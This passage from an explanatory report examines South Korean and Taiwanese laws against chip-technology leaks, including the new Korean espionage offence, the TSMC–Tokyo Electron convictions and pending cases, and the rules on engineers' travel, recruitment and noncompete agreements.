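The sentence is three to 30 years in prison. CNN Indonesia's *Korsel Perketat UU Spionase demi Lindungi Teknologi Chip* (2026) mistakenly gave the penalty as up to three years. Spying for an enemy state remains a separate crime.

Legal and security experts welcomed the new offence because technology cases had often ended in lighter penalties, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* (2026). But it does little to change this for national core technologies, because leaking one abroad already carries at least three years in prison and a large fine, or at least five years if the technology is also on the strategic list. A prosecutor who charges espionage over a listed chip process has to prove more, including a link to a foreign state, for a minimum sentence that is the same or lower.

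Article 98-2 adds more when the technology is not on any list. The former SK hynix employee avoided one conviction because the ministry's notice did not cover the hybrid bonding technology in his documents. An espionage charge would not depend on that notice. But he was sending out a résumé to find a job, and prosecutors would have needed evidence that a foreign state or equivalent organisation had prompted him to act.

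This foreign link is likely to be a problem in many chip cases, because most of the engineers went to companies. Moon points out that the article doesn't name private foreign companies. Prosecutors could argue that a state-backed chip maker is an "equivalent organisation", or that officials used the company to pass on instructions. Taiwan's law is clearer on this point because it covers organisations that a foreign government substantially controls.

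### Is a chip recipe a state secret?

The Criminal Act doesn't define a state secret, so the courts will have to. In a 1997 case under South Korea's National Security Act, the Supreme Court held that a state secret must not be publicly known or widely accessible in the country. It must also be valuable enough to keep secret, particularly because disclosure could endanger national security.

That ruling defined state secrets more narrowly than earlier ones had. According to *간첩죄에 있어서 국가기밀의 개념과 요건해석의 재정립*, a Korean journal article, the courts had not previously required the information to be non-public, and the new requirement excluded much of what had once counted as a state secret.

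Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much technology the definition covers. Moon thinks it may be quite narrow and stresses that putting a technology on the core list does not make it a state secret. The law firm Yoon & Yang thinks courts could read the definition broadly enough to include strategic technologies, core technologies and even trade secrets. But the firm adds in *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026) that only information about as important as a core or strategic technology is likely to qualify.

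Under the 1997 test, some core technologies will probably qualify and others won't. A 600-step recipe for memory chips is secret and very valuable, and prosecutors could argue that losing it harms national security as well as Samsung. They would find it much harder to argue this about a method for making stronger reinforcing bars, which is also on the core list. The government probably can't rely on the list alone and will have to show what harm each leak could do to national security.

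An engineer can check whether her type of flash memory is on the list of core technologies, but she can't look up whether a court will treat her notes as a state secret. If the government wants to use Article 98-2 mainly for technology, it could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing criteria for what counts as a state secret.

### Friendly countries and foreign headquarters

Yoon & Yang writes that Article 104 excludes "activities involving allied countries" from the new provisions because of how South Korea shares information with friendly nations. This exclusion probably does not allow an engineer to pass state secrets to the United States. Article 104 belongs to the *Criminal Act*'s chapter on crimes concerning foreign aggression, and before the amendment it extended that chapter to acts *against* South Korea's allies. Excluding the new provisions from this rule would mean only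 that spying on the United States for a third country falls outside Article 98-2. AsiaOne also reports that the offence covers all foreign countries, so a company with an American parent should not count on an exemption.

Yoon & Yang warns of another risk for companies with foreign parents. Investigators could mistake routine reports to a foreign headquarters, or technical data shared with overseas affiliates, for the disclosure of state secrets to a foreign entity. The firm advises companies to review their information-sharing rules, confidentiality agreements and data security policies.

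The risk seems small for most companies, because a private headquarters in California or Munich is not a foreign state. It is greater for a Korean subsidiary of a state-owned group. If the parent company asks its engineers in Korea for test results on a new battery, and they email the results as they do every month, the request could count as direction by an organisation equivalent to a foreign state, and the email as a disclosure. Whether anyone has committed a crime would then depend on whether the results are a state secret, and nobody has defined that term.

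The government has done little to calm these worries. Yoon & Yang reports that the National Intelligence Service will treat unauthorised disclosures of sensitive information as serious espionage and work more closely with the justice and trade ministries. The word "unauthorised" suggests that the service does not intend to pursue transfers the trade ministry has approved. But the service can't bind the courts, and many everyday exchanges never go to the ministry for approval. The trade ministry has also started a programme that offers companies advice on protecting technology and support for security infrastructure. The programme may help companies control who sends what abroad, but it doesn't tell them which information counts as a state secret.

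China has objected more diplomatically. When asked whether the law, which names no country, was aimed at Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that all countries should protect normal investment and provide a non-discriminatory business environment.

### No known prosecutions yet

No one appears to have been prosecuted under Article 98-2 so far. When the law took effect, the Korean news site Insight wrote that it was not yet clear how investigators and prosecutors would use it. In October 2026, prosecutors charged the three people in the probe card case under the Industrial Technology Protection Act instead.

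Earlier in 2026, two young Chinese nationals went to prison for repeatedly photographing South Korean and American military facilities and trying to intercept air traffic communications. Korean Law Demystified!'s *Filming Fighter Jets Gets Chinese Nationals Prison Time* (2026) calls it the first foreign espionage conviction of its kind, but the court applied the older provisions on general treason, months before the new offence existed.

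A technology case under Article 98-2 could take years to appear. The article applies only to acts committed since 13 September 2026, and investigators took about six years to discover the CXMT leak.

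## Taiwan's first trials over core technology, 2025 to 2026

Taiwan's first convictions for stealing core key technology came in April 2026. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced four current or former TSMC engineers to prison for passing process secrets to the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC chip-making machines. In July the Supreme Court made the two longest sentences final. The same month, prosecutors brought their first charges over an alleged attempt to take core technology to China, but that case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

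### Photographs of laptop screens

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC's Fab 12 on yield, the share of finished chips that function, before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan. His new employer wanted TSMC to use more of its etching machines, which carve patterns into wafers, in the new 2-nanometre process. A machine has to qualify before TSMC will use it in mass production, and a supplier that knows the process details can adjust its machine to fit.

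Chen got those details from people he knew. In August 2023 he met Wu Ping-chun, a former colleague, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Wu opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop and let Chen photograph the screen with his phone, according to the court's summary of the facts, which the news site Domino Theory reported. In May 2025 Chen photographed the screen at the home of another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who had opened a file over a remote connection.

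A third TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database he copied from. Between May 2024 and June 2025 he logged in with the account and password of a colleague who did not know what he was doing. He photographed confidential files and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). These files covered the 14-angstrom process, which is one generation beyond 2 nanometres. (An angstrom is a tenth of a nanometre.)

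It is unclear what the three engineers got in return. They may have seen little harm in helping, since TSMC would have bought the improved machines.

### What TSMC noticed and what it missed

TSMC reported the leak to the authorities on 8 July 2025, after an internal investigation. Prosecutors carried out searches and arrests between 25 and 28 July. By then, Chen Li-ming had been collecting photographs for almost two years.

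As reported in *3 TSMC employees indicted on trade secret theft charges* (Hsieh, Chang and Wu, 2025), the prosecutors' account mentions only "unusual activities", so it is unclear how the engineers were caught. Photographing a screen leaves no download record, and Wu and Ko had access to the files they showed. But a company can log every time someone opens a file, and an engineer who keeps opening files unrelated to his current work may look odd.

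An access log is misleading when someone uses a borrowed password, because it records the wrong person. Chen Wei-chieh was not among the people prosecutors charged in August 2025. Investigators learned of the leak of the more advanced 14-angstrom process only when they found more TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage. When they showed Chen Li-ming the evidence, he confessed and named Chen Wei-chieh as his accomplice.

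### Three rounds of charges

On 27 August 2025 prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko with stealing trade secrets and with the extraterritorial use offence, which punishes taking core technology secrets intending them to be used abroad. Tokyo Electron had already dismissed Chen, and Ko had resigned from TSMC. In December prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan with failing to supervise Chen.

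The third round, on 5 January 2026, concerned the files in the cloud storage. Hsieh and Wu (2026), in *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft*, wrote that these held 14-nanometre technology, but the court said 14-angstrom. Chip makers have been mass-producing 14-nanometre chips for about a decade, while the 14-angstrom process is one of TSMC's most valuable secrets. The mix-up probably comes from the official list, whose relevant entry covers manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below.

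Prosecutors also charged Lu Yi-yin, an employee of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, with destroying evidence. She had deleted Chen Li-ming's photographs after learning that TSMC had discovered what he was doing. The deleted files then reappeared for unknown reasons, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026). Lu told her employer, which told the investigators. She still denied wrongdoing when prosecutors charged her, but admitted the offence at a pretrial hearing.

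### The sentences

The court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026. The table shows the sentences reported in Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), the offences 謝 lists, and what prosecutors requested in January.

| Defendant | Convicted of | Sentence sought | Sentence imposed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, Tokyo Electron Taiwan (formerly TSMC) | Five offences, including taking ordinary trade secrets for use abroad | 14 years (August 2025) and 7 years (January 2026) | 10 years | Dismissed 30 July 2026 |
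| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC | Extraterritorial use offence | 8 years 8 months | 6 years | Dismissed 30 July 2026 |
| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC | Taking ordinary trade secrets for use abroad; extraterritorial use offence | 9 years | 3 years | None |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC | Extraterritorial use offence | 7 years | 2 years | None |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Destroying evidence | 1 year | 10 months, suspended for three years | Pending on 30 July 2026 |
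| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failing to prevent the offences | Fines of NT$120 million and NT$25 million | Fine of NT$150 million, suspended for three years | None |

The extraterritorial use offence carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors could ask for 14 years for Chen Li-ming because they had charged him with several offences, and Taiwanese courts combine the terms. He received ten years, less than half the total prosecutors sought in the two indictments.

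Wu's two convictions fall under different laws, probably because of the dates. He showed Chen the contents of his laptop in August 2023, four months before the extraterritorial use offence took effect, so what he showed could only count as an ordinary trade secret. Ko met Chen in May 2025, well after the law had taken effect. It may also be that some of the secrets did not belong to a listed technology.

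None of the three TSMC employees was convicted of the economic espionage offence. That offence would not have suited the case well, because Tokyo Electron is a private company.

On 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh. It found no error in how the lower court had established the facts or applied the law, and it considered the sentences appropriate. The dismissal made their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Lu's appeal was still pending that day. Her sentence only requires her to pay NT$1 million to the treasury, attend six classes on the law and accept supervision.

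The main case took less than 13 months from TSMC's report to the final ruling. The prosecution of UMC over Micron's secrets took more than four years from the charges to the appeal ruling in 2022. The newer procedure for core technology cases saved time by leaving out a second trial of the facts. The main case also moved faster because some defendants confessed and the company receiving the secrets cooperated.

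### Why the Japanese parent company mattered

Domino Theory reports that it was crucial for the prosecution that Tokyo Electron is based in a foreign country. Chen Li-ming worked in Taiwan, met his sources there and wanted to sell machines to a Taiwanese company. But a Japanese company that uses TSMC's secrets to improve its machines will presumably do at least part of that work in Japan, so the secrets would be used abroad.

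If Chen had taken the same photographs for a Taiwanese-owned equipment maker, prosecutors would probably have had to rely on the Trade Secrets Act. The engineer who opened the file would then have faced a much lighter penalty, even though TSMC would have lost control of the same information.

This distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep technology in Taiwan. It fits less well if the aim is to protect TSMC from harm, because a local supplier could use its knowledge of TSMC's process in machines for other chip makers, just as a foreign one could. Tokyo Electron said after the first indictment that it had found no evidence of the 2-nanometre technology reaching third parties. The offence depends on what the engineers intended, so the court did not need proof that the technology had reached them.

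The ruling matters for many TSMC engineers because much of the world's chip-making equipment comes from companies based outside Taiwan. Engineers have to discuss their process with these suppliers to get machines that work, and TSMC can authorise them to share what is necessary. An engineer who shares more than that as a favour to an old colleague now risks a sentence of at least three years.

The first people to go to prison for the extraterritorial use offence had helped a supplier from a friendly country, although China was the main target of the 2022 amendments. The engineers in the UMC case, who had worked on a project for a Chinese company, avoided prison under the older law.

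A case like this might also come first because it is easier to investigate. Tokyo Electron Taiwan has an office that investigators can search and a large customer it wants to keep, so it had good reason to cooperate. If the photographs had gone to a server in Shenzhen, prosecutors would have had much more trouble finding out what was on the server.

### What cooperation was worth

Ko and Chen Wei-chieh committed the same offence, but Chen's sentence was three times as long. The court said Ko's actions could have made TSMC "lose its competitive advantage". Domino Theory reports that the court gave Ko two years because he had made "a significant contribution to clarifying the facts of the crime".

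Two years is below the three-year minimum, so the court must have applied a reduction, probably the one for people who confess. The court could also have suspended a sentence that short, but it does not appear to have done so, even though Ko had helped.

Chen Wei-chieh had not admitted guilt when prosecutors charged him in January 2026. His sentence was about 70 percent of what they had asked for, while Ko's was under 30 percent. Other differences also matter. Ko let Chen Li-ming photograph a file that Ko was allowed to open, while Chen Wei-chieh used someone else's password for a year to reach files he had no right to see. The court also stressed how sensitive the 14-angstrom secrets were, calling that process the key to keeping TSMC's lead.

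Chen Li-ming's confession is harder to assess. He identified an accomplice, but only after investigators had shown him the evidence from the cloud storage. He had also organised the scheme, and he received the longest sentence despite confessing.

### A company pays for its employee

Tokyo Electron Taiwan is the first company a court has punished under the core technology provisions of Taiwan's National Security Act. Prosecutors argued that the company had supervised Chen Li-ming poorly and not done enough to stop him. They did not have to prove that managers had asked for the secrets or even knew about them.

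The fine was slightly more than the NT$145 million that prosecutors had sought across the two indictments. It also exceeded the NT$50 million maximum for a single extraterritorial use offence, presumably because the company faced several counts. But the court suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million in compensation to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury.

These payments add up to NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), so the suspension saves the company no money, but it sends two thirds of the total to the victim instead of the state. It also gives Tokyo Electron Taiwan a reason to behave well for three years. If the company broke the conditions, a court could revoke the suspension, and the company might then owe the fine on top of what it had already paid.

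Prosecutors acknowledged in January that the company's cooperation had helped their case. Its report about the reappearing photographs may have been part of the reason. Lu tried quietly deleting the secrets, which led to a criminal conviction. Other companies that find a competitor's or customer's secrets on their servers might be tempted to do the same.

The case gives less guidance on what a company must do to avoid liability in the first place. A contract clause against bringing files from an old employer would not have stopped Chen, who collected his material after he changed jobs. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used the photographs to review and improve its machines. If so, someone could have asked how a marketing employee had obtained TSMC's confidential process data.

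The payments are seven and a half times UMC's final fine in the Micron case, but they are small for a major equipment supplier. Tokyo Electron said the affair had no impact on its financial results, according to the Taipei Times. It promised to strengthen compliance and auditing across the group. Losing TSMC's trust would probably cost the company far more than the court's penalty.

### A planned company in China

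The second prosecution began with a spying investigation into Ding Xiaohu, a man from Hong Kong who prosecutors say was building a network of agents in Taiwan for the Chinese military. Prosecutors found signs in the evidence they had seized that he had also worked with a deputy manager at TSMC. The deputy manager's surname is Chen, but nothing suggests a link to the Tokyo Electron case.

Ding allegedly took instructions from a Nanning office of the political department of China's Central Military Commission. He visited Taiwan repeatedly, posing as a businessman or tourist. Prosecutors say he recruited a man surnamed Huang, who introduced him to the deputy manager. Ding died before he could face charges.

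According to prosecutors, he and the deputy manager spent May 2023 to February 2024 planning a company in China called CSMAC, which would analyse semiconductor materials. The deputy manager drew up a "Blue Ocean" plan to hire chip specialists from Taiwan. To convince Chinese investors and technical experts that he knew TSMC's processes and materials, he allegedly copied 21 documents without permission and studied them at home. Prosecutors described the documents as a mixture of core technology secrets and ordinary ones (謝, 2026, *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 起訴求刑7年*).

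The former SK hynix employee in South Korea had a similar motive when he put company secrets in a résumé to impress Chinese employers. Both men allegedly used the documents to prove their expertise, and the recipients may have been more interested in the men than in the files.

*Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports that TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated and recovered all the copies before any technology reached China. It is unclear when this happened or whether TSMC told the authorities at the time. Investigators searched five locations on 28 May 2026, more than two years after the alleged planning. A Korean company in the same position would have had to report the leak immediately.

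On 20 July 2026 prosecutors charged the deputy manager under Taiwan's National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act and asked for seven years in prison. They called it the first case in which someone meant to take core technology secrets to China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026), a report in the trade publication DIGITIMES, says prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees. However, the prosecutors' own statement describes only one defendant, as does *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* (Liu). The number four may come from the searches in May, when investigators questioned three suspects and a witness.

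Timing may be a problem for the prosecution, because the two offences took effect on 11 December 2023, after more than half of the alleged planning period had passed. Any copies the deputy manager made before that date can fall only under the Trade Secrets Act.

Prosecutors also have to prove what the deputy manager wanted the documents for. Their statement accuses him of intending to use them in China, which matches the extraterritorial use offence. Economic espionage would be harder to prove. Prosecutors may know that Ding answered to the Chinese military, but the deputy manager may have believed he was starting a business with a private investor, and Ding can no longer say what he told the deputy manager.

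The former TSMC manager cannot use the fact that the documents never reached China as a defence, though a court might count it in his favour at sentencing. A spokesperson for the prosecutors told Nikkei Asia that the case "remains highly significant" despite the failed attempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*.

Two days after the indictment, a judge ordered him detained for three more months (林, 2026, *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押*). No verdict appears to have been issued by early December. Prosecutors want a seven-year sentence, but that is a poor guide to what he would receive if convicted, because they requested the same term for Ko, who cooperated and received two years.

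### An executive moves to Intel

The best-known of the three cases has not led to criminal charges so far. Lo Wei-jen was a senior vice president at TSMC, where he oversaw research and helped bring its 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre chips into mass production. He retired in July 2025 after 21 years there, and in October he returned to Intel, an American competitor where he had previously worked for 18 years.

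TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen (羅唯仁), a former executive who joined Intel, in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court. It accuses him of violating the Trade Secrets Act and an agreement not to work for competitors, according to 陳 and 陶 (2026), in *羅唯仁涉台積電「營業祕密」 工研院榮譽院士資訊全摘除*. ChannelNews' *Ex-TSMC Executive’s Homes Raided Amid Trade Secrets Dispute with Intel* reports that prosecutors raided his homes in Taipei and Hsinchu and seized computers. The authorities later began to seize his shares and property, according to Zafar (2026), in *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel Amid*.

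After the dispute began, Taiwan's economics ministry suspended an honorary title he had received in September 2025 from the Industrial Technology Research Institute, the government-backed laboratory that helped found Taiwan's chip industry. By July 2026 the institute had removed his profile from its website. The lawsuit and the national security investigation were both still under way that month.

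TSMC says there is "a high probability" that Lo uses or discloses its secrets or passes them to Intel. Intel replied that moving between companies is "a common and healthy part of our industry" (Lee and Blanchard, *Taiwan Raids Home of Executive in TSMC-Intel Dispute*). A civil court might restrict what Lo does at Intel on the basis of a high probability, but a criminal conviction would require proof that he misused particular secrets.

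Prosecutors had photographs in the Tokyo Electron case, and they have a list of 21 documents in the China case. If they find copied files on Lo's computers, his case could closely resemble those two. If the files also covered a listed technology, the obvious charge would be the extraterritorial use offence, because Intel is a private foreign company.

Without such files, the case would depend on what he remembers. Someone who ran research at TSMC knows which approaches to a 2-nanometre chip failed, and a competitor could save months of experiments by asking him. Taiwan's law bans unauthorised disclosure of secrets even if they aren't written down, so telling Intel's engineers what failed could be a crime. But prosecutors would need a witness or a record of what he said, most likely from inside Intel.

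## Rules on engineers' travel and job changes

TSMC's lawsuit against Lo Wei-jen is based partly on his agreement not to work for competitors. Such agreements are one of several ways Taiwan and South Korea restrict engineers who have not misused any secret. Taiwan also requires some engineers to get permission before visiting mainland China, and it bans Chinese companies from recruiting through disguised offices. South Korea lets companies have key staff officially designated and, in some circumstances, check whether those staff have left the country.

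### Permission to visit China

Taiwan's travel rule is in its law on relations with mainland China, often called the Cross-Strait Act, which the legislature amended in May 2022 along with the National Security Act. People who work on a core key technology in a project with enough government funding need approval to enter mainland China. So does anyone who left such a project, or whose government funding ended, less than three years ago. The rule took effect on 28 April 2023, the Taipei Times reported, but it could not apply to anybody until the cabinet published the first list of technologies that December.

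The funding rule applies when the funding covers more than half of the project's budget. The government explained that because the constitution protects freedom of movement, the restriction has to be the least intrusive one that achieves its purpose. It took the 50 percent threshold from other laws, including those on state-owned companies and public procurement.

This threshold leaves out most of the engineers who have appeared in court. TSMC pays for most of its own process development, so an engineer who knows the 2-nanometre process can presumably fly to Shanghai without official permission. The rule probably didn't apply to the TSMC deputy manager accused of planning a company in China. It fits the Hestia Power affair better, because a government-backed laboratory co-founded that company, according to DIGITIMES. In 2021 the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese civic group, argued that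 the proposed rule covered too few people to stop the theft of secrets, the Taipei Times reported.

Whenever the list changes, funding agencies have three months to check their projects, including those whose funding ended within the past three years. A panel of at least five people reviews each project that may involve a listed technology, and the project leader can attend and explain the work. If the panel decides that it does, the organisation running the project must name the leader and everyone who knows its technical secrets. The funding agency passes the names to the immigration authorities and tells the people concerned. The official form records each person's identity number, any foreign passport, the technology, and the restriction's start and end dates. Because the check covers projects whose funding has already ended, a researcher could leave a project and only later find out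 that she needs permission to travel.

People still working on a project can't apply for just any trip. The permit rules in 全國法規資料庫, as amended in December 2025, accept five reasons:

- visiting a spouse or close relative who has a registered household in mainland China
- an emergency, such as the illness or recent death of a spouse or close relative there
- exchanges or meetings related to their work
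- an event that their organisation has chosen them for or agreed to
- changing planes or ships on the way to another country

The list of permitted reasons does not include holidays or job interviews, and current staff may not study in China. An older official guide allowed visits to relatives up to the fourth degree, such as first cousins, but the present rules allow them only up to the third. Former staff don't have to give a reason from the list, but they need approval for every trip during the three years.

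Travellers must apply at least seven working days ahead, except in emergencies. The funding agency adds its comments, and then a panel decides. Its members come from the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry, the Mainland Affairs Council and other agencies. Travellers must file a report within seven working days of returning and include any threats or inducements that put them at risk of breaking the rules.

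Travelling without permission carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about $65,000 to $325,000 in 2023). Even the minimum seems far too high for some breaches, such as a researcher changing planes in Shanghai without permission. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, reported that in 2021 the education ministry fined a professor NT$300,000 under the same act for leading three Chinese state-funded research projects without permission over about ten years. It questioned whether that fine was proportionate to what the professor had received.

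Taiwan does not appear to have published how many technology staff have applied to travel to China, or how many it has refused. The closest evidence concerns civil servants, who have needed permission for much longer but face much smaller fines. Over ten years, authorities disciplined hundreds of them for unauthorised trips there, and the Control Yuan feared that several times as many had gone unnoticed. Larger fines may deter engineers better, but an engineer can still meet a Chinese employer in Singapore, where the rule doesn't apply.

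### Recruiting behind a front

Chinese companies can recruit Taiwanese engineers without requiring them to travel by opening offices in Taiwan, so the 2022 amendments to the Cross-Strait Act also cover employers. A Chinese company, or a company elsewhere that it has invested in, needs approval and a registered branch or office before it can do business in Taiwan. Operating without approval now carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to NT$15 million, up from one year and NT$150,000. Anyone who lends such a company their name to do business faces the same penalty. Lending a name for a disguised investment carries a fine of up to NT$25 million, although Hsieh and Liu (2022), in *Penalties set for economic espionage*, gave the figure as NT$2.5 million.

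Taiwan's economics ministry counts a company based outside Taiwan and China as Chinese-funded if Chinese businesses provide more than 30 percent of its money or hold more than 30 percent of its shares. The ministry bans even approved branches from doing research and development, to stop them poaching staff. They may only collect and analyse data for market surveys, Chung and Liu reported.

According to the Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院), the head of a Beijing company wanted to design chips in Taiwan, which bars Chinese companies from investing in chip design. In 2015 he used a Cayman Islands company as a front to buy a set-top box business from the Taiwanese chip designer Sunplus for NT$330 million, and passed the deal off as ordinary foreign investment. In February 2026 the court sentenced a man surnamed Lu to eight months in prison for his part in the scheme. The head of the Beijing company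 is still wanted. In a separate case in April 2025, the Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院) fined a company NT$500,000 for operating without approval and gave its head a suspended six-month sentence.

These penalties are much lighter than those for stealing core technology, but the authorities use them far more often. In 2022, security agencies uncovered 31 cases of Chinese companies operating and recruiting without approval, and seven thefts of trade secrets for China, according to the Control Yuan. In 2023, the justice ministry investigated 28 cases of illegal poaching and three of trade secret theft.

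One likely reason is that these cases are easier to prove. A prosecutor has to show who is behind the office and that it had no approval, but doesn't have to identify a secret or prove what the engineers intended. Investigators can also act before anyone hands over a file. But punishment can come late. In the Sunplus case, the sentence came eleven years after the purchase.

### Designated specialists in South Korea

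South Korea gives employers most of the responsibility. Article 10 of the Industrial Technology Protection Act requires them to manage staff turnover but gives them no power to stop anyone from leaving, and the Act doesn't specify what managing turnover involves. In CSET's translation, companies, universities and the state also have a general duty to try to protect researchers from unfair treatment.

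The Strategic Industries Act goes further, but only for the shorter list of strategic technologies. A company can ask the trade minister to designate particular jobs or people who handle a listed technology, and the minister decides after a committee chaired by the prime minister considers the request. The application must include the reason for the designation, how long it would last, and each person's name, date of birth, career history and education. Shin & Kim lists designation among these companies' obligations, but the text of the act makes applying optional.

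Designation allows the company to offer the engineer a special contract, but doesn't by itself restrict her career. The contract can bar her from taking a job in the same line of business abroad for a set period, and the act sets no maximum length for that period. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) adds other possible terms, such as telling the company about a new job or business and accepting disciplinary measures for breaking the contract. As of the end of 2022, neither text required her to report trips abroad.

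On the face of these texts, the company doesn't have to give the engineer much in return. The contract may cover allowances, benefits, career support and ways to extend her working life, but neither the act nor the decree sets a minimum payment. The government must prepare measures that encourage designated staff to stay in the domestic industry, and it may pay part of the cost. Contracts must follow a standard form, which the trade minister sets after consulting the labour minister, so an engineer's protection depends a good deal on the form's terms.

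The company can also ask the trade minister to obtain a designated employee's immigration records from the justice ministry. It needs her consent, a serious concern that strategic technology will leak abroad, or a substantial reason to suspect that she has leaked technology or broken her contract. The records could help a company that has heard a rumour about a former engineer working in Hefei. But they show only when she left the country and came back, and a trip to China could be a holiday.

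South Korea does not appear to have published how many people it has designated. In October 2026, the government said it would create incentives for key staff and provide information to check whether they had moved abroad, Financial News reported. The Strategic Industries Act already provides for both, so the announcement suggests that those provisions have not achieved much in four years.

### Promises not to join a competitor

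An ordinary contract can also stop an engineer from joining a competitor after she leaves, whether or not her work involves a listed technology. South Korean and Taiwanese courts enforce such contracts within limits.

Taiwan's Labor Standards Act has limited noncompete agreements since December 2015. The employer must have a legitimate interest to protect, and the employee must have had access to its secrets. The restriction must be reasonable in scope and last no more than two years. The employer must also pay reasonable compensation, at least half of the employee's average monthly wage for each month of the restriction. Payments made during employment don't count.

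South Korea has no equivalent statute for ordinary contracts. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, judges have weighed the employer's interest against the length and breadth of the ban, the employee's former position, the reason for leaving and any compensation. An employer that pays no compensation has a weaker case but doesn't automatically lose.

The best-known Taiwanese ruling predates the statutory limits. Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at TSMC, left in 2009 under a contract that barred him from working for competitors for two years. In 2010 he began lecturing at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, a partner of Samsung, and he joined Samsung the following year, after the ban ended. TSMC sued him over the risk to its trade secrets. In August 2015, when Liang had been at Samsung for four years, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working there until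 the end of that year, well beyond the two years in his contract.

An SK hynix engineer who had worked on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI processors, left the company in July 2022 after agreeing not to work for competitors for two years. He later joined Micron. In February 2024, with less than five months of the two years left, the Seoul Central District Court barred him from working for Micron until late July. It set a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed.

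Both companies won, but the rulings came late. Chip makers keep improving their processes, so an engineer's knowledge is worth most in the first months after leaving, when a court may not yet have ruled. The contract may still deter new employers, who would rather not hire someone a court could order to stop work. This deterrent is weaker if the employer is in China and the engineer is prepared to stay there.

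A Korean employer might have a stronger case for enforcing a ban on changing jobs if the employee is designated under the Strategic Industries Act, since the government has already recognised the employee's importance. Judges would probably still consider how long the ban lasts and what the company paid for it.

### Suspicion, recruitment and research

South Korean engineers objected to the designation system before it began. In KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (2022), one leading engineer asked whether the plan amounted to "treating engineers as potential criminals", and a law professor feared it could become an excuse for monitoring private citizens. A trade ministry official replied that companies had asked for restrictions on leaks by key staff.

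That reply is only partly convincing. According to the same article, companies didn't want to hand over lists of their best engineers, which they treat as trade secrets and hide even from other departments. A central database would be very useful to a foreign recruiter. Companies may have wanted a way to check on staff who leave without wanting the government to hold such a list.

Engineers are formally free to refuse the special contract, but it would be awkward to refuse to promise loyalty to the company that decides their next promotion. Taiwan's travel rule is mandatory, but engineers there at least know which trips it covers and when it ends.

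Foreign engineers can be designated in South Korea too. A lawyer told KED Global that recruiters would have to warn them about the monitoring, which could make it harder to attract talent from abroad. JETRO took the question seriously enough to commission a report from the Korean law firm Kim & Chang on a Japanese chip engineer who moves from a Korean company to a Japanese one. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer foreigners apply. Korean chip makers have become far more profitable since 2022, which could easily outweigh any deterrent effect.

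Critics in Taiwan worried that the travel rule would discourage companies from working with the government. Yang Chung-hsin, a civil servant writing in the Taipei Times after the 2022 vote, argued that companies might turn down public contracts if their staff couldn't visit China freely for three years after leaving. This makes sense for a company with customers or factories in China. TSMC can do without the subsidy, but a small company developing new battery cells may not be able to, so the rule most burdens companies that depend on public money. There are no figures on how many companies have turned down such funding.

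Researchers at public institutions find it harder to avoid the rule. Academia Sinica (中央研究院, 2025), Taiwan's national academy, tells staff on listed projects that they must comply, and has its own procedure for reporting trips to China, including stopovers. Researchers can still go to work-related conferences in China with approval, but the rule makes these harder to attend than conferences in Japan, and a researcher with no strong reason to go may not apply.

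### When work at home ends

Some engineers leave because a foreign company offers more money, and others because their careers at home are nearly over. Yang thought low pay in Taiwanese industry was the root cause, and that penalties would not deter the most senior people, who could move abroad with their families and never return. In South Korea, many companies cut older employees' pay in the years before retirement, under what is called the wage peak system. An experienced engineer in her late fifties can therefore see her salary shrinking when a Chinese company offers to double it.

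Restrictions are hardest to justify for older engineers. A two-year ban on working for competitors may be a nuisance for a 35-year-old, but it could end a 58-year-old's career. It is also harder to argue that an older engineer should turn down the only companies that want to hire her if her own employer no longer wants her.

In a September 2026 column, *반도체 기술 지키려면 '사람'부터 붙잡아야*, 권서아 of the Korean news site iNews24 quotes Kim Hyung-joon, who heads a national chip research programme. Kim says engineers used to leave with files and now leave with what they have memorised. 권서아 suggests exempting people with key skills from uniform retirement ages and pay cuts, or finding ways for them to pass on their experience after they retire, but admits that this would not stop leaks by itself.

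Unlike the restrictions described here, continuing to employ such people gives them a reason to stay. But it costs money, and a company would have to choose whom to keep without knowing who would otherwise have left. The Korean decree already lets companies include extended employment in a designated specialist's contract, but no published results show how many have done so or whether the engineers stayed.

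## What the enforcement record shows about deterrence

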